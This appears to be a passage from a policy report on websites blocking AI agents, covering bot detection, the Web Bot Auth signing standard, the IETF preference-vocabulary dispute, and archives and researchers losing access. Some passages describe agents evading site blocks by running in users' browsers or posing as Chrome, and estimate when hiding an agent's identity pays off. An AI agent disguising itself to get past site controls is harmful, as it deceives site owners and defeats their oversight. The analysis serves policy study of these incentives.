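Meta, one of the richest companies in the world, couldn't keep Muse on Amazon. Its largest rivals have faced similar blocks. The Verge's October report, quoted in Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026), names agents from OpenAI, Google and the start-up Instinct as well as Meta's. A French trade report, *Les sites web tel qu'Amazon, Delta et JPMorgan Chase ferment leurs portes*, adds xAI's Grok.

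A small builder can avoid many of these blocks by running its agent in the user's own browser, where a site often can't identify it by internet address or browser name, according to *FP-Agent* (2026). The builder needs no licence or list of verified addresses, so an open-source project can use this design as easily as OpenAI can. Since the Perplexity ruling, it is also the legally safest design in the western United States.

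The agent does need a complete browser. Chen and colleagues found that 12.9% of the sites that served an ordinary Chrome window refused a stripped-down version that runs without a screen, even though it identified itself as Chrome. This route may narrow further as bot detection improves.

Large companies have some advantages. ChatGPT and Gemini have arrangements with Shopify that a start-up would struggle to get, and Meta is helping to write Poppy, a standard that Muse already uses, though any agent can read Poppy's public files. Companies that own the platform where the task happens have a more lasting advantage. In most countries Meta AI is the only general-purpose assistant that can work inside WhatsApp, and Grok Bot comes with a ready-made connection to X. The OECD warns that companies active at several stages of the AI business can favour their own products and make it harder for users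 to switch, even while model prices fall.

The evidence on accounts consists mostly of company announcements, which show who refuses whom. No one has counted how many bookings, purchases or payments fail for large builders compared with small ones, and Schwab's count of login attempts covers only one agent at one broker. No data therefore support the claim that account blocks favour the largest AI companies. The known cases fit better with the idea that the blocks favour whoever owns the account system.

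### What platforms and networks gain instead

Cloudflare and Akamai carry traffic for 49% of the sites that Chen and colleagues tested but account for 75% of the refusals, so much of what an agent can read depends on these two companies' detection rules and default settings. Of the 1,522 sites that refused at least one of the eight AI names in the test, 726 refused all eight, which suggests a single setting rather than eight separate decisions. Site owners may not always know what that setting does. Of the refusals of bots that fetch pages for users, 88% came from sites whose robots.txt files don't bar those bots. Some owners probably chose the block and never updated the file, while others may have accepted a setting without thinking about agents.

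Middlemen may keep a similar position in data sales. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas point out that a buyer has to see a dataset to judge it, and can then copy it. Both sides therefore need a middleman they trust. The people who made the material usually gain little, and only seven of 24 major deals pay them. Le Monde's journalists are an exception, because their unions won a quarter of the paper's licensing revenue.

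Falling model prices strengthen platforms further. The OECD's quality-adjusted index of language-model prices fell nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. Model developers have to compete on price because an agent's maker can choose between several good models, but it can get Reddit's posts only from Reddit and Amazon's checkout only from Amazon. Economists would expect the scarcer side to take more of the profit. The invented budget, in which pages cost five times as much as reading them, illustrates how large the platforms' share could become.

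It hasn't gone far yet, since licensing is still a small part of Reddit's revenue and AI companies rarely pay for single pages.

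## Does gatekeeping make agents easier to oversee?

A platform has to recognise an agent before charging it or turning it away, and can then record what the agent did. Overseeing an agent means knowing which agent acted, for whom and with what permission. It also means being able to stop the agent and letting people outside the companies involved check what happened.

Suppose a guest's agent books the Lisbon hotel for the wrong weekend, and the guest disputes the charge. If the agent worked through the guest's own browser, the hotel can't tell from its log whether the guest, the agent or a thief made the booking.

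### How an agent signs its requests

Web Bot Auth is a proposed standard that would show the hotel whose agent is calling. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, adopted the current draft on 1 September 2026. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe a process that works like this:

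1. The agent's operator creates a pair of linked keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key in a file at a fixed address on its own website.
2. Before each request, the agent uses the private key to compute a signature. The signature covers at least the hotel's web address, the operator's address, and the times between which the signature is valid.
3. The agent sends the signature with its request, along with the operator's address.
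4. The hotel, or the network in front of it, fetches the public key from that address unless it already has a copy, and uses it to check the signature.
5. If the signature is valid, the hotel can log the operator's address and decide whether to admit the agent.

Any program can copy ChatGPT's user-agent string, but it can't produce OpenAI's signature without OpenAI's private key. Signing is also cheaper than the usual alternative, publishing a list of the servers' internet addresses. A start-up that rents cloud servers uses the cloud company's addresses, and buying its own costs money and takes specialist knowledge.

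OpenAI signs requests from its Operator agent, Google is experimenting with signatures, and Cloudflare, Amazon's cloud firewall and the web host Vercel check them, according to *web-bot-auth*, a post on a personal blog.

### What the signature leaves out

A valid signature proves that the sender holds a key published at a particular address. If that address is on openai.com, the hotel can be fairly sure that OpenAI is responsible for the agent. If it is on a domain registered last week, the hotel learns only whether the same party has visited before. An operator can also switch to a new address, and Meunier and Major don't try to prevent this. They designed the scheme for honest operators who want sites to recognise them.

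The signature doesn't prove that the agent behaves well or that its user asked for the booking. In its basic form, it doesn't cover the contents of the request, such as the dates and the room, so anyone who obtains it can reuse it for other requests to the same hotel until it expires. The draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours. Encryption makes the signature hard to intercept, but intermediaries that handle the traffic can see it. An operator can also sign the page address and the contents, and should do so for an agent that spends money, but the draft doesn't require it.

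Operators also have no quick way to cancel a stolen key. They can remove it from their published file, but each site keeps accepting the key until its stored copy of the file expires, which takes a day in the draft's example.

Chowdhury's terms.txt proposal partly identifies the user. The agent carries a token from an identity provider, a company that vouches for people's logins. The token names the agent's operator, so a thief can't use it with another operator's agent. It also specifies which site the agent may visit, what it may do there and when the permission ends. The user appears under a different pseudonym at each site, so the hotel and a newspaper can't match their records, although the identity provider could.

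Such a token would show the hotel that a real guest had allowed this operator's agent to make bookings, but not which weekend the guest had asked for, because that instruction is in the guest's conversation with the agent. To settle the dispute, the hotel would have to ask the guest to confirm each booking, as Meta and Sierra's Poppy standard allows, or get the conversation from the AI company.

### Who can see an agent, and who can stop it

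| Party | What it can see | How it can stop the agent |
|---|---|---|
| The hotel | Requests to its own site | Block the operator, or cancel the guest's permission |
| A content delivery network | Requests to every site it carries | Withdraw the operator's trusted status on all of them |
| A wallet or card company | Payments | Enforce a spending limit |
| The AI company | The instruction and usually each step | Shut the agent down |
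| An outside researcher | Only what one of the others shares | Ask one of the others to act |

Platforms' controls are useful for overseeing agents. A ServiceNow administrator can pause one agent without affecting the others, and a Cloudflare Wallet is meant to cap what an agent can waste. Chowdhury's server records each receipt in a log where every entry depends mathematically on the one before it. If the site has shared the latest entry with someone else, it can't later change an earlier entry without that person noticing.

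A platform may also be stricter than the agent's maker. The company selling an agent wants it to complete as many tasks as possible, but a bank has to handle the complaint if the agent sends rent to the wrong account, so it has a good reason to refuse reckless agents. Platforms also have reasons to refuse careful agents that belong to a competitor, and a log of the refusal doesn't show which reason applied.

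When an agent works across several platforms, each platform sees only part of the task. If an agent books a hotel, changes a flight and emails the guest's employer, three companies each have a record of one step, and each record may look normal. The AI company can usually see the whole task, unless the agent is open-source and runs on the user's own computer.

Companies with logs seldom share them; Schwab's count of login attempts is a rare exception. Columbia Journalism Review reports that publishers also can't see who reads their coverage through AI tools. Still, more than 75% of news executives in a Reuters Institute survey expect agents to affect publishers greatly.

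### Why hiding can pay

When an operator identifies its agent, it gives sites a way to block or charge that agent. Based on Chen and colleagues' test, out of every 100 pages that sites serve to an ordinary browser, Anthropic's real fetcher would get about 96. An agent that identifies itself honestly but that sites can't verify would get about 82, and it might get about 93 if it posed as Chrome.

Suppose Cloudflare catches a well-known company hiding and blocks it from every site it carries, about a fifth of the web.

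| Pages obtained out of 100 | Declares itself | Hides successfully | Hides and is caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known company | 96 | 100 at most | 76 |
| Unknown builder | 82 | 93 | 82, under a new name |

The well-known company gains at most four pages by hiding and could lose 20, so it benefits from hiding only if the chance of getting caught is below one in six. The unknown builder gains 11 pages and risks no lasting loss, because it has no reputation to damage and can start again under another name. Under these assumptions, the threat of blocking deters only companies that sites already recognise.

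Charging for access gives operators more reason to hide their agents. At two cents a page, an operator saves 60 cents by not declaring an agent that reads 30 pages to answer a question. Operators can also misstate what a crawler is for. One publishing executive told Digiday that their company sends training bots to TollBit's paid gateway but lets search bots in, and that it relies on AI companies to identify each type.

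Some operators hide their agents' identity. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its Verified list in 2025 over its undeclared crawler, and Perplexity's shopping assistant didn't identify itself to Amazon either. Nobody knows how many agents go undetected, because counts include only those that somebody recognised. Removal from the list doesn't seem to have reduced Perplexity's crawling, which grew much faster in 2026 than the visits it sent to websites, though Cloudflare may have restored its status after the removal.

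Sites respond to hidden agents with stricter detection, which also catches people on VPNs and researchers' browsers. Sites can better encourage agents to identify themselves by giving declared agents something hidden ones can't get, such as a subscriber's access under terms.txt. A shop that blocks declared agents outright gives them no such incentive and will probably see more disguised ones.

### Private rules and the right to appeal

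Cloudflare can now withdraw "Verified" status from a bot that breaks its rules on using content. According to Chowdhury, bots that reproduce content in full can't get the status. That rule is aimed at services that republish articles, but it could also exclude archives, whose purpose is to keep complete copies. Cloudflare could make exceptions, and it works with the Internet Archive to monitor bots.

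An operator that loses its status can ask Cloudflare to reconsider, or ask each site's owner to let it in. Owners choose their own settings, but a small builder can't write to thousands of them. No court or independent panel routinely reviews Cloudflare's decisions on status. A builder could try competition law, but that takes years and requires proof that Cloudflare dominates a market. By contrast, when the European Commission ordered Meta to open WhatsApp, the Commission had to publish its reasons and Meta could appeal to a court.

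Cloudflare's September defaults show how much one company's choice can matter. Two weeks beforehand, McKay and Spina (2026) warned in *AI is eating website traffic, websites are blocking AI* that up to 30% of the world's top sites would disappear from Google's AI summaries. That estimate was probably too high even for the original plan, which mostly affected new domains and free customers. Cloudflare alone made that plan and then dropped its block on Googlebot, but it gave smaller operators no similar exception.

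Web Bot Auth could weaken this control because any site can check a signature without an intermediary. A companion IETF draft, *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), describes a card on which an operator states its agent's purpose and expected request rate. Anyone, including a university or consumer group, could publish a list of such operators. Site owners could choose that list over Cloudflare's, though most would probably keep the one that came with their service.

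### The standards dispute

A second IETF group, AI Preferences, is trying to agree on words that a site can put in robots.txt to tell AI companies how they may use its pages. It began in January 2025 and expected to finish that September. Instead, several participants raised basic objections, according to the IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025).

The main objection was that AI is a technique and not a purpose. Search engines use AI at almost every stage, and so do translation and accessibility tools, so a site that refused "AI" would be refusing much more than it meant to. The group's leaders proposed three categories that describe what happens to the page:

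- **Foundation model production** covers training or fine-tuning a large model.
- **AI output** covers using the page to generate an answer for a user.
- **Search** covers answers that link to the source and show only word-for-word excerpts.

Under the new categories, a travel magazine could refuse training and AI output but still allow search. But if it refuses AI output to stop chatbots from summarising its hotel guide, it may also be asking a blind reader's assistant not to describe the page. Digital Medusa's *Missing Notes on AI Training Standards and Policy* argues that users can lose summaries, translations and assistants when a site opts out under a broad definition.

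The IETF's AI Preferences Working Group still hasn't agreed on a vocabulary. In summer 2025 its members split over a broad category for using pages in AI systems, and Open Future (2026) called the two positions irreconcilable. Members have since criticised "AI output", and others worry that sites which refuse training will lose their place in search results (IETF, *AI Preferences Working Group Materials*). At a 2026 meeting, one participant called the use of pages in AI answers the central issue. The August 2026 draft, *AI Preference Vocabulary* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), still carries a warning that its contents do not reflect consensus.

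Meanwhile, companies with a product to sell have moved ahead. Cloudflare defined its own categories in a blog post and applied them to its customers within three months. The IETF's process is slower, but anyone can join its mailing lists and read the minutes. Participants still need time and often travel money. IPTC's *The IETF AI Preferences Design Team workshop* lists Mozilla, Google, Microsoft, Cloudflare, Anthropic, Meta, Adobe and the non-profit Common Crawl among those present at a London meeting.

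The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026) objects to both groups' work. It accepts that aggressive bots can overload a site and supports efforts to stop them. But it worries that under Web Bot Auth, sites will admit only a preapproved list of signed bots and refuse "competitors, dissidents, or anyone who hasn't paid". Researchers, archivists and start-ups would then lose access to pages that any person can read. EFF also fears that preferences in robots.txt could become legally binding in some countries.

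Both fears have some basis. Reuters and Time already work from lists of approved crawlers, and the Web Bot Auth draft lets a site refuse an unsigned request and demand a signature. The EU's AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose models to respect machine-readable refusals, so an agreed vocabulary would probably gain legal force there quickly.

Publishers and advertisers argue that an open web needs money to survive. In February 2026, the Interactive Advertising Bureau, an American trade group, proposed a law that would let publishers claim payment when AI companies profit from their work. Its chief executive warned that unchecked scraping could leave the internet a "shadow of its former self", according to Axios' *Ad lobby seeks law to protect publishers from AI scraping* (2026).

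EFF's argument is stronger against mandatory signatures than against signatures in general. Sites already crudely refuse unfamiliar software, and a signature at least lets a site admit one small research crawler while refusing others. The harm would come if sites began to treat every unsigned visitor as hostile, which a technical standard can't prevent.

### Local newspapers against the Internet Archive

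The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine saves old versions of web pages, which are useful for checking agents. If an agent quotes a refund policy that isn't on a shop's page, a saved copy can show whether the agent invented the policy or the shop changed its page.

*More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive's access*, a Nieman Lab report by Deck and Tameez (2026), found 241 news sites in January that barred at least one of the Archive's bots in robots.txt. By May the total was 382, of which 342 were local sites, nearly all in the United States. Many belong to five of the country's seven largest local newspaper owners, so a few head offices probably made most of these decisions.

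Publishers fear that AI companies will take their articles from the Archive instead of paying for them. No publisher has confirmed to Nieman Lab that this has happened. The Archive says it limits bulk downloads and watches for scraping (Internet Archive). But some of these publishers are in copyright suits against OpenAI, which gives them reason to block every way of getting their articles anyway.

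The count measures attempts to keep the Archive out, not how many pages are missing from it. The Archive can ignore a robots.txt rule, and some of the rules name bots that it says it doesn't use. The often repeated figure of 23 major news sites has the same problem. According to WIRED extracts in beSpacific's *The Internet’s Most Powerful Archiving Tool Is in Peril*, those sites block a bot called ia_archiverbot, but the Wayback Machine's director, Mark Graham, told Nieman Lab that the service doesn't use that bot.

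Even so, where the blocks work, journalists and readers lose access to archived stories. B.J. Mendelson, who edits a newsletter in a part of New York with few surviving newspapers, depends on archived stories from outlets that have closed. More than 200 journalists signed a petition in support of the Archive. The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive’s Wayback Machine* points out that newspapers sometimes edit published stories quietly, and that readers can't see what changed without an outside copy. Some of the publishers use the Wayback Machine for their own reporting.

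Techdirt's *Blocking The Internet Archive Won’t Stop AI* (2026) compares blocking the Archive to a newspaper forbidding libraries to keep its back issues. The comparison is fair as far as readers are concerned, but a library's paper copies were never a convenient source of training data for a competitor's product.

Publishers are also leaving Common Crawl, a free collection of web pages that many academics use. By April 2026, 20 publishers, including CNN, NBC and USA Today, had opted out, and their trade association had asked Common Crawl to remove older material too (Bloomberg's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026)). They have a stronger case against Common Crawl than against the Wayback Machine, because AI companies do train on Common Crawl's data.

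### What researchers have lost

Until 2023, Twitter let approved academics download up to 10 million posts a month for free. X now charges half a cent a post, so the same volume would cost $50,000 a month, and it would exceed X's self-service limit of 3 million. In a 2023 survey by the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, reported by Reuters, researchers listed 30 cancelled projects about X, 47 stalled ones and 27 that had moved to other platforms. Researchers who had lost access were probably more likely to answer, so the survey doesn't show what share of all projects were affected. In August 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists used to follow what spread on Facebook, and replaced it with a library with stricter access rules. Reddit still gives academics access, but only after it approves them.

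Researchers who collect public pages themselves often run into blocks meant for AI companies. In their 2024 audit of 14,000 web domains, summarised by Chowdhury, Longpre and colleagues found that restrictions on AI crawlers grew within a year from almost nothing to cover over a quarter of the text from the best-maintained domains. They warned that robots.txt cannot distinguish research and archiving from commercial training, so publishers who want to block one of these uses often block them all.

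The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to let qualified researchers see information that is already public on the platform, if the researchers are studying "systemic risks" such as disinformation. Since October 2025, researchers vetted by a national regulator can also request data that isn't public.

The law is enforced, but slowly. In December 2025, almost two years after opening its case, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly because X obstructed researchers' access to public data and its terms banned them from scraping. In October 2025 the Commission also reached a preliminary view that Meta and TikTok made access too burdensome and left researchers with incomplete or unreliable data.

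The Act doesn't help much with AI agents. It doesn't cover most newspapers, hotels or small shops, and a researcher studying how often agents make mistaken purchases would have to argue that such mistakes are a systemic risk. The United States has no comparable right. The Ninth Circuit's Perplexity ruling makes studies that rely on volunteers' browsers legally safer, but it doesn't require platforms to hand over anything.

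### Exemptions for research and archives

Most proposals try to let sites refuse AI companies without shutting out everyone else. They differ in who has to agree.

| Remedy | Who has to act | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Separate permissions for archives and research | Each site | A crawler can lie about its purpose |
| Negotiated limits on an archive | Archive and publisher | The public loses easy access |
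| Legal right to copy for research | Lawmakers | Doesn't force a site to serve the page |
| Legal right to platform data | Lawmakers and regulators | Covers only the largest platforms |
| Payment law for AI companies | Lawmakers | Publishers may keep blocking anyway |

Chowdhury's terms.txt includes separate purposes for archives and research, so a newspaper could let the Internet Archive copy its articles for free and charge a training crawler for the same pages. Signatures would make this safer, because the newspaper could allow free copying only for requests signed by the Archive. The newspaper would still rely on the Archive to keep AI companies from accessing the copies.

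As a compromise, the Guardian still lets the Internet Archive's crawler copy its articles but keeps them out of the Archive's API and the ordinary Wayback Machine search pages. This preserves the articles but makes the copies harder for journalists to use now. Opening them to everyone after a fixed delay would protect most of the commercial value of news, with little inconvenience to historians.

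The EU's 2019 copyright directive already lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, including archives, copy works for computer analysis in their research, provided they have lawful access to them. Publishers can't remove that right by contract, but they can opt out of the directive's broader exemption, which covers everyone else, including AI companies. This division is good in principle, but the directive gives no one a right to access a site. Without anyone breaking a contract, a bot check that blocks a university's crawler can therefore prevent the copying that the exemption allows.

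Signed identity could help here too. A university could publish its crawler's key on its own domain, and a site could admit crawlers from a list of such domains while blocking other bots. This would be fairly easy for universities, but an independent researcher or a reporter at a small newsletter would need some organisation to vouch for them, and whoever ran the list would decide who counts as a researcher.
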